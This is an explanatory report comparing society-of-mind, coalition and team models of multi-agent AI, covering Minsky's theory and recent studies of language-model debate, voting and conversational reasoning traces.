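# Society of mind, coalition and team as models of multi-agent AI systems

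## Three ways to describe a group of AI agents

A multi-agent system is a group of artificial agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Three models of such groups have been in use for decades. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described a mind as a great many simple parts working together, none of them intelligent, and called this a society of mind. Game theorists study coalitions, groups whose members keep their own goals and join forces because they benefit from doing so. A team, as the term is used here, is a group whose members choose what is best for the group, even when another choice would benefit them more individually. The same collection of programs may fit all three descriptions equally well when its members lose little by cooperating, but not when helping requires a sacrifice.

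### Agents, goals and payoffs

An agent is a system that takes in information and chooses actions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Context-Aware Multi-Agent Systems* (Du, Thudumu and colleagues, 2024) adds that an agent acts to achieve specific tasks or goals and may consist of software, hardware or both.

Minsky's definition of a goal does not require a mind. In the *Glossary and Bibliography* of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), a goal is a representation, inside some mechanism, of an end state that the mechanism's actions tend to bring closer. Unlike a light switch, a route planner has a goal in this sense, since it stores a destination and acts to get closer to it.

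A private payoff is what an outcome is worth to one member, apart from what it is worth to the group. It can measure things other than money or pleasure. For a delivery robot, it might be the number of parcels delivered minus the battery charge used.

The source of such numbers depends on the kind of system. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each guided by a numerical reward. The designer writes the reward, so the training target is explicit, though a trained agent may pursue something else. A language-model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with a role, instructions and usually tools. It normally gets its task in sentences, without a table of payoffs, so anyone who wants to know its payoffs has to infer them from its behavior.

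*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes such a group at work. The researchers gave up to five copies of one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2) twenty programming subtasks that together made up, for instance, a library of mathematical functions. In one experiment they assigned the subtasks in advance, and in another the agents chose for themselves. The reasons for using several agents are practical, because a single agent can take in only a limited amount of text at a time and can miss context, stall or make things up. But agents in a group can overwrite one another's work or act on outdated information. These problems can arise even when the agents' goals don't conflict. Two agents with the same aim can write to the same file at the same moment, and an observer could easily mistake the collision for rivalry.

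### A favour that costs 2 and is worth 5

Suppose that agent A can help agent B. Helping costs A 2 units, in computing time say, and is worth 5 units to B.

If A considers only its own payoff and B offers nothing, A refuses, because it would lose 2 by agreeing and nothing by refusing. B would gain more than A would lose, but A doesn't take B's gain into account.

Now let B pay. If B hands over a transfer *t*, A ends up with *t* − 2 and B with 5 − *t*, so both gain whenever *t* lies between 2 and 5. At a transfer of 3, A gains 1 and B gains 2; at a transfer of 4 it is the other way round. The two gains always add up to 3, because the payment only moves the surplus about. It need not be a payment in the ordinary sense either, since a return favour will do. This is the coalition in miniature. A's motive is exactly what it was when it refused, and the only change is that B has made helping worth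 A's while. (How members ought to divide a surplus is a subject in itself, with the core and the Shapley value as its standard tools.)

If A is a team member, it instead adds its own loss of 2 to B's gain of 5 and finds that the group's total rises by 3. It therefore helps without payment, even though it ends up 2 worse off than if it had not helped. If the same help were worth only 1 to B, the total would fall by 1, and a good team member would decline. Theories of joint commitment are attempts to explain why A keeps to the arrangement when helping leaves it worse off.

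Minsky's parts do not weigh costs against benefits. In *The World of Blocks*, an early passage of the book, he imagines a child stacking blocks and supposes that a part called Builder does the work by calling on simpler parts such as Add, Find and Get. Builder contains no knowledge of towers, only switches wired so that one can activate or silence another. Minsky assumes throughout that a part is either fully active or fully quiet, so if A is a part of this kind, it fires when the connection from B switches it on and otherwise does not. The cost of 2 and the benefit of 5 may be real for the child, who has limited time and attention, but no part compares them. B could not bargain with A either, because, as Minsky points out in *Communication Among Agents*, small parts like Get are too specialised to interpret wants and needs.

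Minsky calls these parts "agents", but they fall well short of what most researchers now mean by the word. A part like Get has no goal and, like a switch, can hardly be said to choose.

When B can reliably compensate A, a coalition and a team of well-informed members carry out the same favours, namely those that benefit B more than they burden A. The two groups differ when B has nothing that A values, or when A has no reason to believe that B will compensate it afterwards. The coalition member then refuses and the surplus of 3 is lost, while the team member still helps.

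The team has a weakness that the coalition lacks, though, because A has to know what the help is worth to B. Suppose B reports a benefit of 5 when the true figure is 1. A team member believes the report, helps, and leaves the group worse off by 1. A coalition member would ask for a payment of more than 2, which partly guards against false reports because B would have no reason to pay that much for a gain of 1.

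The same problem calls for a different repair in each kind of system. Suppose agent A does not help agent B when it should. In a coalition, the operator has to change the terms so that A benefits from helping. In a team, A probably doesn't know what B needs, and better terms would change nothing. In a society of mind, the operator has to change the connections between the agents.

This arithmetic assumes that A's 2 and B's 5 are on the same scale. In reinforcement learning, the designer can choose the scale. When agents act for firms or people, money is a rough substitute. Language-model agents with instructions in plain English have no obvious unit, so "the total rises by 3" is a way of describing which choices the agents make, not a measurement.

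### Duration and motive

The distinction between coalitions and teams is older than language-model agents. In *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, Horling and Lesser (2005) sorted the multi-agent systems of their day into nine forms of organisation, including coalitions and teams, plus compounds of these. They describe coalitions as "goal-directed and short-lived". Agents form a coalition for a purpose, and it dissolves when the need has passed, when it no longer suits the purpose, or when too many members have left. In a team, cooperative agents have agreed to work toward a common goal, and they try to maximise the team's utility rather than their own.

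This distinction mixes up how long a group lasts with whose payoff counts. Horling and Lesser's own examples show that short-lived groups are not always self-interested. They allow for coalitions among fully cooperative agents, and they describe work by Shehory and Kraus (1998) in which cooperative agents with different abilities group together to carry out tasks, some of them too big for any one agent. They also describe a system by Lerman and Shehory (2000) in which self-interested buyers in an electronic market join or leave a shared purchase order in search of the lowest price. Both groups are called coalitions, but A would charge for its help only in the second.

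Self-interested agents can also form long-lived groups. Horling and Lesser describe one such group, the congregation, which works rather like a club. Agents with matching abilities or needs stay near one another because this makes partners easier to find. Each member maximises its own long-term utility, and there is no group reward. A team, by contrast, may form for a single goal and then disband.

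From here on, this report names groups by their members' motives. The buyers are a coalition, and so is a congregation, however long it lasts. Cooperative agents that put the group's total first are a team, even if they work together for ten seconds. Motive predicts much better than duration whether an agent will do a favour that leaves it worse off. The drawback is that motives have to be inferred, while anyone can see how long a group lasts.

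It also departs from much current usage. Du and colleagues adopt Horling and Lesser's categories in a table but omit the difference in whose utility each kind of group maximises. They describe coalition members as pooling resources while keeping some independence, and team members as having clear roles and trusting one another. Elsewhere they divide multi-agent systems into cooperative ones, whose members share an objective, and competitive ones, whose members pursue their own. A coalition of self-interested agents does not fit this division well, because its members cooperate in order to pursue their own objectives.

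The meaning of "team" has become even looser in writing about language models. Mieczkowski and colleagues use it for any set of language-model agents that coordinate by dividing up tasks, specialising in roles and exchanging messages. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a more formal definition, in which each agent is a model placed in one of nine roles taken from management research, and all the agents share one mechanism of coordination. Both definitions are sensible for their purposes, but neither includes payoffs. A group that meets either one may therefore not be a team in the stricter sense, because its agents might drop the common task for a better offer.

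The term "coalition" has stayed closer to its origins. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models language-model agents as players in a hedonic game, in which each player cares only about who else is in its own group. Each agent ranks the groups it could belong to, using the value per head, which is what the group can achieve together divided by its number of members. A and B's cooperation yields 3, so the value per head is 1.5, the same amount each would get with a transfer of 3.5.

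### Two kinds of society

"Society" causes worse confusion, because its two technical senses are close to opposites. The *Prologue* to Minsky's book introduces the phrase "society of mind" for a scheme in which many small processes, each mindless by itself, make up a single mind. The parts cannot exist outside that mind or move to another. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, says a typical part is on the scale of a subroutine in a computer program, and warns against picturing these societies as human communities, because the parts are highly specialised, unlike general-purpose creatures such as people.

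Horling and Lesser use "society" differently, to mean a lasting, rule-governed environment that agents of different kinds, with different goals, enter and leave. Their standard example is an electronic marketplace, where buyers and sellers each try to maximise their own utility. Such a marketplace is not a mind, so this report uses "society of mind" for Minsky's model and "open agent society" for Horling and Lesser's.

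An open agent society is a setting in which A and B may meet. It does not itself determine what A does when B needs help, although its rules might set a price for help or require A to give it. Coalitions and teams can form inside it, as Horling and Lesser note, and so can hierarchies. Some of its members may never interact with each other.

### Three questions to ask of any group

Real systems rarely fit a definition exactly. Horling and Lesser acknowledge that they chose extreme examples of each form to keep the classes distinct, and that designers often break a form's rules to make it more useful. Asking specific questions about a system is therefore more productive than looking for the right label.

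If the parts of a system have no goals of their own, the society of mind is the natural model, and talk of bargaining or loyalty is out of place. Whether they have goals depends on how finely one divides the system. Minsky writes in the *Prologue* that the parts of you that balance a teacup "want" to keep the tea from spilling, but this is shorthand, since he insists that each part by itself does something that needs no thought. He also holds that larger assemblies of parts, which he calls agencies, may have different goals within one person without the person being aware of it. So a mind might consist of simple parts without goals at one level and be something closer to a coalition at the next. A language-model agent is not one of these simple parts, because it can easily interpret a polite request to get an apple and put it in a pail, which is Minsky's example of a message that a small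 part could never interpret.

A single favour does not show whose payoff an agent is trying to maximise. Horling and Lesser describe an experiment by Sen (1996) with self-interested agents that delivered packages. Some of them recorded who had helped them and how much effort it took, and became more inclined to help agents with which they had a favourable history. A population containing these reciprocators did better than a selfish one. An observer who saw a reciprocator help a neighbour for nothing might have mistaken it for a team player, though it was self-interested. Whether an agent helps is more informative when it can expect nothing in return, for example because the other agent is about to leave or cannot tell who helped.

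*Would it leave for a better offer?* Take A and B again, with a transfer of 3, so that A nets 1 by helping. An outsider offers A a job that would take the same time and net it 2. A coalition member leaves unless B raises the transfer above 4, and B can do this and still gain. A team member stays even with no transfer, because the group's total, including A's own earnings, is 3 if A helps and only 2 if it takes the job. If the outside job would net A 4, the group's total is higher if A takes it, so a team would send A to the job. Leaving is therefore a sign of self-interest only when it lowers the group's total. In many language-model systems, the agents cannot leave because the program that runs them decides when each one starts and stops. Staying is then not evidence of either kind of membership, and one has to look at smaller departures open to the agent, such as neglecting the common task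 in favour of its own part of the work.

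## Minsky's theory of a mind made of mindless parts

The parts of Minsky's mind cannot leave it or recognise a better offer. They have no loyalty to the whole, because no part contains a description of it. Minsky therefore had to explain how such parts could produce intelligent behaviour.

The theory grew out of a robot that, as Singh recounts, Minsky, his colleague Seymour Papert and their students built at MIT toward the end of the 1960s. It used a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. Building it took several years and hundreds of small programs, and no single method worked well alone. For instance, the robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, and also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there. Minsky and Papert came to think that even stacking blocks was too much for the kind of problem solver commonly favored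 at the time, which Allen Newell had described in 1962 as "a single personality" that explores its options and carries one context throughout. They tried to write a book together in the mid-1970s but abandoned it because the ideas were not mature, and Minsky continued alone.

### Builder

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) divides Builder's work into choosing a place for the tower, adding a block, and deciding whether the tower is high enough. To add a block, Builder switches on Add, which switches on Find, Get and Put in turn. Find uses See to locate a block, Get uses Move and Grasp to pick it up, and Put uses Move and Release to set it on top. Grasp would close the hand on a cup in the same way. If the tower is still too low, Builder switches on Add again. In *Hierarchies*, a later section of the book, Minsky compares Builder to a senior executive who is far from the workers who make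 the product.

Minsky points out that this outline leaves out most of the difficulty. If Find picked a block at the base of the tower, Get would topple it, so Find has to tell free blocks from blocks already in use, which means interpreting the scene in light of the task. If the tower sways, a real builder has to guess whether the foundation is weak or the last block landed too roughly. Minsky's rule in *The World of Blocks* is that whenever a part turns out to need a complicated ability, the theorist must replace it with a group of simpler parts.

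Minsky calls Builder an *agency* when he describes it from outside, as something that knows how to make towers, and an *agent* when he describes it from inside, where there are only switches and it knows nothing. Likewise, a driver treats a steering wheel as an agency for changing direction, but when something goes wrong, a mechanic treats it as one agent among several, which turns a shaft that turns a gear. An agency can therefore be the same object as an agent. Minsky uses the word "agency" when he is interested in what the parts accomplish together, rather than what each does separately.

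One agency usually uses another without containing a description of how it works. Minsky calls this exploitation, but doesn't mean that it is unfair. In *Exploitation*, he compares it to asking for a cup at dinner, where the request contains no picture of a cup and relies on the listener's memory to supply one. He thinks a society gets its power from its agencies not needing these details, because Builder would never finish a tower if it had to deal with every muscle and nerve.

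### When parts conflict

Most children also like to knock towers down, so Minsky adds a part called Wrecker. When there is nothing to smash, Wrecker may switch on Builder to make a tower. Eventually the tower is high enough to set off Wrecker while Builder is still adding blocks.

In *Conflict*, Minsky first considers letting Wrecker prevail, since it activated Builder, but finds this too simple for a real child. He supposes instead that both parts answer to a common superior, Play-with-Blocks, and that a prolonged conflict between them weakens Play-with-Blocks, making it less able to suppress its rivals, Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. If the conflict continues, it weakens Play, one level up, and Eat or Sleep may take control. Minsky calls this the principle of noncompromise. According to MIT's *Glossary of Terms*, which reprints definitions from the book, the takeover "dismisses"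 the conflicting parts.

Two children in the same position might bargain, agreeing to add two more blocks before smashing the tower. One would get a taller tower and the other a louder crash. Builder and Wrecker cannot reach this agreement because neither can represent an offer, so the society may miss an outcome that serves both activities. The takeover also does not depend on the merits of each activity. Eat can win because Play has weakened, even though the child is no hungrier than before. In the theory's defence, a long deadlock is a fairly good sign that the present activity is getting nowhere, and it takes little computation to detect.

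*Papert's Principle*, an excerpt from Minsky's book (1988), describes a more constructive version. In its example, a child compares two quantities, and a part called Tall signals "more" while a part called Thin signals "less". An administrative part called Appearance passes on a signal if it receives only one. If it receives both, it outputs nothing, which leaves the question to another agency. Papert's principle is that much of mental growth consists of adding administrators like this one to manage skills the child already has.

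Minsky considered settling such conflicts by a market, in which control goes to the highest bid and the most urgent need bids highest. In *Cross-Exclusion* he imagines an animal that is very thirsty but slightly more hungry. It walks to the North Plain to eat, but after one bite it is thirstier than it is hungry, so it sets off for South Lake. After one sip it turns back toward the food, and it keeps walking back and forth while both needs grow.

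Minsky instead proposes wiring the competing parts so that each inhibits all the others. Suppose hunger has a strength of 10 and thirst a strength of 9, and that at each step each loses half the other's strength. (These numbers are an illustration, not Minsky's.) After one step they are at 5.5 and 4, after two at 3.5 and 1.25, and after three thirst is at zero, so a small initial difference has given hunger total control. The winner then stays active until a strong outside signal dislodges it, so the animal no longer leaves for the lake after one bite of food.

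The argument succeeds against a market that reopens after every bite and ignores the length of the walk. Bidders that took the walk into account would switch much less often, but they would have to estimate distances and future needs, which is more than Minsky allows his simple parts to do. Cross-exclusion is also hard to reconcile with his working assumption that a part is either fully active or fully quiet, since it depends on some parts being stronger than others. One way to reconcile them is to treat an agency's strength as the number of its active parts, although Minsky does not put it that way.

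### K-lines

Minsky proposed that memory works through K-lines, short for "knowledge-lines". When a person solves a problem or has a good idea, a wire-like K-line attaches itself to whichever agents are active at that moment. The person later remembers the solution or idea by activating the K-line, which switches the same agents on again and returns the mind to something like its earlier state.

In *K-Lines*, Minsky uses an analogy from an MIT student, Kenneth Haase. Before repairing a bicycle, a person smears their hands with red paint, so that every tool they use gets a red mark. The next time, they can lay out all the red tools before they start. Other jobs get other colours, so a screwdriver may end up with several.

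In an earlier memo, *K-Lines*, Minsky (1979) specifies that a K-line restores only a *partial* mental state, one that involves some of the mind's agents, so remembering last year's repair does not make you forget that you now have a different bicycle. In *Societies of Memories*, Minsky suggests attaching a new K-line to the older K-lines that were active at the time, rather than to every active agent. Someone who saw a kite yesterday recognised it with the help of earlier memories of kites, and the new memory can reuse these.

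The scheme's weak point is that the wrench that did not fit also gets a red mark. Minsky admits that K-lines would need "more clever policies" to work efficiently, but the basic theory does not supply them. Some later work avoided this problem by recording failures as well. Singh traces one such method, derivational analogy, directly to the K-line theory. A program using this method stores the whole search that led to a solution, including dead ends, and replays it when a similar problem comes up.

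### Parts that stop or watch other parts

Much practical knowledge is about what to avoid, and Minsky assigns it to two kinds of part, suppressors and censors. According to the course slides in MIT Media Lab's *Society of Mind* (2015), a suppressor blocks an action after the bad idea has occurred, while a censor works earlier, on the states of mind that usually lead to the idea. If a child once burned a hand on a stove, a suppressor would stop the hand as it reached for the stove again, and a censor would turn the child's thoughts elsewhere before the idea of touching it arose.

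Minsky explains in *Censors* that a censor can't prevent every mistake by intervening as early as possible, because the earlier it acts, the more states of mind it has to recognise. If each state could arise from ten others, a censor acting one step ahead would need to recognise ten states, and one acting three steps ahead would need to recognise a thousand. Even so, he suspects that parts like censors make up most of human memory.

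In *B-Brains*, Minsky divides the brain into two parts, A and B, to catch faults that can arise in thinking about any subject, such as going round in circles. Only the A-brain connects to the outside world, and the B-brain's inputs and outputs all connect to A. When A repeats itself, becomes disordered or gets stuck in detail, B can interrupt it or shift it to another level of description. B can do this without information about A's goals, much as a management consultant can recognise that a firm is disorganised without knowing its trade.

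Because of the same ignorance, the B-brain may mistake adding up a long column of figures for a loop and interrupt it, which Minsky offers as an explanation of boredom. A C-brain could watch the B-brain in turn, and so on upward. Minsky also warns that the system might become unstable if A and B monitored each other too closely.

### Why this is neither a coalition nor a team

When Wrecker switches on Builder to get something to smash, Builder starts because a signal reached it, and it would start in the same way if the signal came from Play-with-Blocks. Although this resembles one agent hiring another, Builder gets nothing in return and does not consider whether the crash is worth the work.

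Builder loses nothing when the tower is destroyed, because nothing in Builder records what a tower is worth. Builder also cannot refuse to work. A part that loses a conflict becomes inactive, but its connections remain, and the next signal will activate it again. No part represents the whole child, so none can compare its own loss with the group's gain.

Larger agencies complicate this, because Minsky lets them have goals, meaning stored end states that they work toward. He calls such an agency a difference-engine, and Builder, taken as an agency, might well be one. A goal of this kind determines the direction in which an agency works, but bargaining also requires payoffs, which measure how much one outcome is worth compared with another. Later theories give sub-agents payoffs and let them negotiate.

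Minsky's earlier view was a little closer to that idea. An unpublished 1976 draft by Minsky and Papert, quoted by Singh, describes "sub-persons" that talk with one another, some of which have strategies for dealing with others. But no agent in the draft has significant intelligence by itself, and the agents in the published book use much simpler signals.

### The person inside the person

The oldest objection to theories of this type is that they explain a person's intelligence by putting smaller intelligent persons inside, which psychologists call homunculi. Minsky raises the problem on the first pages of his book, where he writes that explaining the mind by parts with thoughts of their own would be circular. He compares such theories to a famous nineteenth-century chess machine that had a man hidden in it.

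His answer is the rule of replacement described above. If each level consists of simpler parts than the one above it, and the lowest level consists of switches, the series ends and the explanation is not circular. Similarly, a bridge can consist of I-beams and rivets that are not themselves small bridges. The argument is sound within its limits, and the MIT robot suggests that engineers could carry out the replacement in full for one narrow task.

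For most of the mind, nobody has done so. Minsky's diagram labels one part See, and that part has to recognise blocks of any colour at any distance, even when they are poorly lit or partly hidden. Naming that ability does not explain it. The B-brain is a harder case. A circuit can detect a loop without intelligence by comparing A's present state with its recent ones. But Minsky also wants the B-brain to make A remember whatever "B considers good", which requires a standard of goodness. Part of his answer is that children adopt many of their goals from parents and other people they are attached to, whose praise and blame change what the children aim at. This explains where the standard comes from, but much less about how a mindless part could apply it.

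In a 2007 remark that appears in Closer to Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind*, Minsky said that the brain contains "no place that knows everything", because too much happens in it for any one part to follow. This is a good reason to doubt that an all-knowing supervisor is in charge. But a part with limited knowledge could still have a great deal of control, and Minsky's own managers come close to this.

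### How parts without a common language cooperate

If the parts are as simple and as different as Minsky says, it is unclear how they could communicate anything complicated to one another. As Singh explains, Minsky wanted a theory in which the parts would not need shared definitions of their signals, and he offered several ways to do without them.

The simplest way for one part to influence others is to switch them on through a K-line, which requires no message. Another method uses a bundle of wires that many parts share. Each sender attaches to a random selection of the wires, and receivers gradually learn which patterns to respond to. If each pattern uses ten of a hundred wires, two random patterns share only one wire on average, so receivers rarely confuse them. A third method directly links two descriptions of the same thing. For example, one agency might represent a cup's position relative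 to the body and another its position in the room. When one description changes, the link changes the other, so each agency already has the information when it needs it.

In *Society of Mind*, an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with the same main title as the book, Minsky (1991) responded to four reviews of the book. One reviewer, Dyer, proposed other ways to build frames from networks of simple units. A frame is a structure with slots for the typical parts of a situation, such as who acted and with what tool. Minsky explained more fully in his reply how one agency could convey a complex idea to another. The sending agency rebuilds the idea step by step, each step produces a signal, and the receiving agency performs a matching step with its own materials.

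Singh observes that this works only if the two agencies agree well enough on what the signals mean. That agreement requires some of the shared convention Minsky had hoped to do without. Minsky could accept this requirement more easily than most theorists because he held that thoughts are ambiguous and that a mind has to tolerate some misunderstanding among its parts.

### Where the parts come from

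A K-line can bring Find and Grasp together again, but it cannot create them. The book gives several explanations of where such agents come from. Infants start with what Minsky calls proto-specialists, inborn agencies that provide crude first solutions to problems such as feeding and keeping warm. These improve by using agencies that develop later. Minsky attributes skills that nearly everyone acquires, like walking, to predestined learning, in which inborn and outside constraints leave little room for any other result.

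Minsky also distinguishes several ways to learn from examples. A child who sees three different arches might store each separately or form one description that covers them all, such as two uprights with a block across the top. If neither helps, the child can describe the arches in new terms.

These distinctions are sensible, and the account of inborn beginnings at least avoids the mistake of assuming that a mind builds itself from nothing. But the theory lists kinds of learning without giving a procedure for learning. An engineer who wanted to grow a Builder from experience would still have to decide when the system should form a new part and which existing parts deserved credit for a success. This is the problem of the painted wrench on a larger scale.

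### Whether anything could refute it

Minsky's test for such a theory was whether machines that use it can be made to think, and the theory has hardly been tested that way. Singh, who admired it, wrote in 2003 that few people had tried to implement much of it, which he attributed partly to Minsky scattering its mechanisms through the book. Some researchers built parts of it. Maes made a planning system out of distributed agents. Hearn used several of Minsky's elements to direct a simulated robot, and later wrote a programming language based on K-lines. If any of these projects had failed, that would have been evidence against only a few of the theory's mechanisms.

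Some of the claims are also hard to test because, if censors make up most of memory, most of memory consists of things that people do not think, and Minsky grants that these are difficult to study. Other claims, such as cross-exclusion, are easier to test. Cross-exclusion implies that a small advantage should lead to complete control and that this control should then resist small changes. An experimenter could look for both effects.

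Minsky noted striking similarities between his theory and a rival, Soar, although their aims are almost opposite. Soar, a program architecture that Newell and others developed, aims to produce all of thinking from a small set of uniform mechanisms. It stores the results of past problem solving in chunks that resemble K-lines, and it responds to an impasse by changing its approach, much as a mental manager in Minsky's theory brings in another agent. Singh calls the main difference "almost philosophical" and adds that one could build a society of agents on top of Soar.

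Minsky's boldest and probably most testable claim is that the power of intelligence comes from diversity and "not from any single, perfect principle". A system that acquired most human skills through one uniform learning procedure would count against this, and large neural networks have gone a long way in that direction since Singh wrote. A defender can answer that uniform training still produces a society, because it fills the network with many specialised mechanisms. This answer has some force only if the defender can say in advance what a network that was not a society would look like.

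## Societies of mind built from language models

Since 2023, several research groups have used Minsky's phrase "society of mind", or a variant of it, for systems built from language models. They use it loosely, because a language model is far more capable than Minsky's switch-like agents and can usually attempt its group's whole task alone. The systems also differ in what they treat as an agent, which may be a whole model, a persona in a single model's output, or a short set of instructions.

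### Models that question one another

In *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023) connected up to 129 neural networks that communicated mainly in English. They define such a society as a set of agents, each pursuing its own objective, and a set of rules for which agents communicate with which.

One of their smaller societies answered multiple-choice questions about pictures. Three of its five members were vision-language models, which take in an image and produce text about it. The other two, an organizer and a leader, were copies of a language model that could not process images. The organizer read the question and wrote a sub-question, the vision models answered it, and the organizer used their answers to write the next one. After a fixed number of rounds, the organizer summarized the exchange and the leader chose an answer. The society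 answered 67.42% of the questions correctly, against 60.3% for the best single model in the comparison.

This is close to what Minsky called exploitation. The organizer relies on the vision models to interpret images, but contains no description of how they do it. Using a common language departs from Minsky's theory. Zhuge and colleagues chose English so that they could add or replace a model without changing the rest, and so that people could take part.

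In a second version of the picture society, the members saw one another's answers and voted on them. This "democracy" did worse than the "monarchy" with a leader. The researchers suggest this may be because the vision models understood language poorly and so voted badly. The largest society wrote prompts for an image generator. It had 26 artists, each made of three language models and assigned a style such as Cubism. Its 50 critics, who had professions such as law, voted on the artists' proposals. Zhuge and colleagues found the resulting pictures more artistic than those from the original short prompts, but they judged this informally, and a single model asked to write a longer prompt might have done as well.

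Their definition gives every member of these groups its own objective, as in a coalition, but in practice that objective is a role the researchers wrote. The Cubist gains nothing if its proposal wins the vote, and the experiments gave it no other reason to put its own success ahead of the picture.

### Debate against a simple vote

Yilun Du and four colleagues proposed multi-agent debate in 2023. Several copies of a language model first answer a question independently. In each later round, every copy reads the others' latest answers and reasoning, then keeps or revises its own. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), which follows the same procedure, takes the majority answer after the last round as the final answer. Du and his colleagues reported that debate improved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies.

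Three copies of a model that discuss a question for three rounds write nine answers, so comparing them with one copy that answers once is hardly fair. A fairer baseline is one model that answers nine times without discussion and uses its most common answer. If a model is right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority of five attempts is right about 68% of the time, even if all the wrong attempts agree.

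*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared an immediate vote among five copies of a language model with votes after two, three or five rounds of debate, on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and the immediate vote 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The immediate vote had the higher average with both models, although debate produced several times as many answers. Debate did better on some benchmarks, such as commonsense questions with Qwen, where its best result was 85.7%, against 83.0% for the immediate vote.

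Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent starts with six counters for the right answer and four for a wrong one, and gives the right answer with probability 6/10. It then reads five answers, including its own, and adds one counter for each. On average three of the five are right, so it ends up with nine counters for the right answer and six for the wrong one, and its belief in the right answer is still 60%. A single debate can raise or lower this belief, but its expected value stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

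The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore arguments. Debate is supposed to help because an agent that made a mistake can recognise it when it reads better reasoning. An agent that did this reliably would give more weight to right answers, so its expected belief in the right answer would rise. The theory allows for this, and Choi and colleagues improved debate by changing the procedure so that correct answers had more influence. The theorem leaves open whether arguments can persuade agents and describes only what happens when they don't. The experiments suggest that small models are often close to that case.

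*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports a much larger re-test with 23 fairly small open models. Averaged over four tasks, accuracy was 80.4% for a single answer, 84.4% for three agents debating for three rounds, and 84.8% for a vote over nine independent answers. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process, because every agent reread the others' answers. Debating agents corrected one another more often than they made answers worse, but nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Voting on the same number of answers helped at least as much without any exchange.

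The same study bears on Minsky's claim that the power of intelligence comes from diversity. When the researchers gave each agent a distinct personality, average accuracy fell to 81.9%. Three nearly identical personalities did the most harm, so the problem seems to have been the personalities themselves rather than the differences between them. Teams of three different models also did about one percentage point worse when they debated than when they voted. This is only weak evidence against Minsky, because he had in mind parts that work in different ways, and a language model told to speak like a Zen master still works the same way. The picture society of Zhuge and colleagues is a better example of his kind of diversity. It combined models that could see with models that could reason about what they saw, and the combination helped.

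Other re-tests vary considerably around this result. In the worst case in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 20.7% on difficult arithmetic problems with debate, 24.7% with a single answer and 48.3% when each copy reviewed its own work in isolation. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that additional rounds before the vote lowered accuracy on one question-answering benchmark. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate slightly beat voting on average, but many of its wins and losses cancelled out. Debate succeeded more clearly in *MADIAVE* (2025), where models had to infer attributes that the input only implied. With ten model calls for each method, debate scored 87.9% and voting 86.7%.

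Ferreira and colleagues used small models partly because the strongest models already score so high on these benchmarks that there is almost no room for improvement. Debate may help more when stronger models work on harder problems. In the cases studied so far, though, most of its advantage over a single answer comes from making several attempts. Separate attempts aren't a society in Minsky's sense, because every copy does the same job.

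### Conversation inside one model

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for a society within a single model. They studied reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning, called a trace, before answering. They hypothesized that these models reason better because their traces simulate a conversation among people with different perspectives.

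The researchers gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. The main comparisons were with DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-IT, the ordinary models from the same families as the reasoning models. Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, then counted several kinds of conversational behaviour in each trace. The statistical analysis compared models on the same problem and adjusted for trace length, since a longer trace has more room for these behaviours.

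DeepSeek-R1's traces were much more conversational than DeepSeek-V3's. The share of traces that repeatedly posed and answered questions was about 35 percentage points higher, the share that repeatedly shifted perspective 21 points higher, and the share that repeatedly reconciled conflicting views 19 points higher. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46, 38 and 34 points, and its traces also contained more open conflict between views. Both reasoning models showed more negative reactions, such as disagreement, and more positive ones. In DeepSeek-R1, most of these behaviours were more common on harder problems.

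The adjustment for length is necessary, but it works well only where the two kinds of model write traces of similar length. If the reasoning models' traces are nearly all longer, the analysis has to extrapolate to lengths at which one kind of model has few traces. The differences are so large that length is unlikely to explain them entirely, and the researchers did not rely on this comparison alone.

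They also intervened inside a smaller model, which was derived from DeepSeek-R1 and has 8 billion parameters. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, they found a feature that activates on words such as "Oh!", which mark surprise or realisation. About two thirds of its activations in ordinary text occurred in conversations. They tested the model on the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Amplifying the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 problems from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

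Amplifying the feature increased all four conversational behaviours that the researchers counted. It also made the model check its results far more often, abandon failed attempts and set intermediate goals. The researchers attribute part of the gain in accuracy to these habits and a larger part to a direct effect, meaning one that did not pass through the habits they measured. This direct effect could still come from some other useful habit unrelated to conversation.

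Amplifying randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than amplifying randomly chosen features of other kinds. Amplifying the surprise feature improved accuracy far more than either. This suggests that much of the surprise feature's effect comes from something more specific than a conversational style, plausibly from noticing that an attempt has gone wrong.

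The training experiments started with Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model with no instruction tuning. The reward depended 90% on a correct Countdown answer and 10% on the required format, and nothing in it favoured conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and answers became more frequent, and so did conflicts between perspectives. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly increased.

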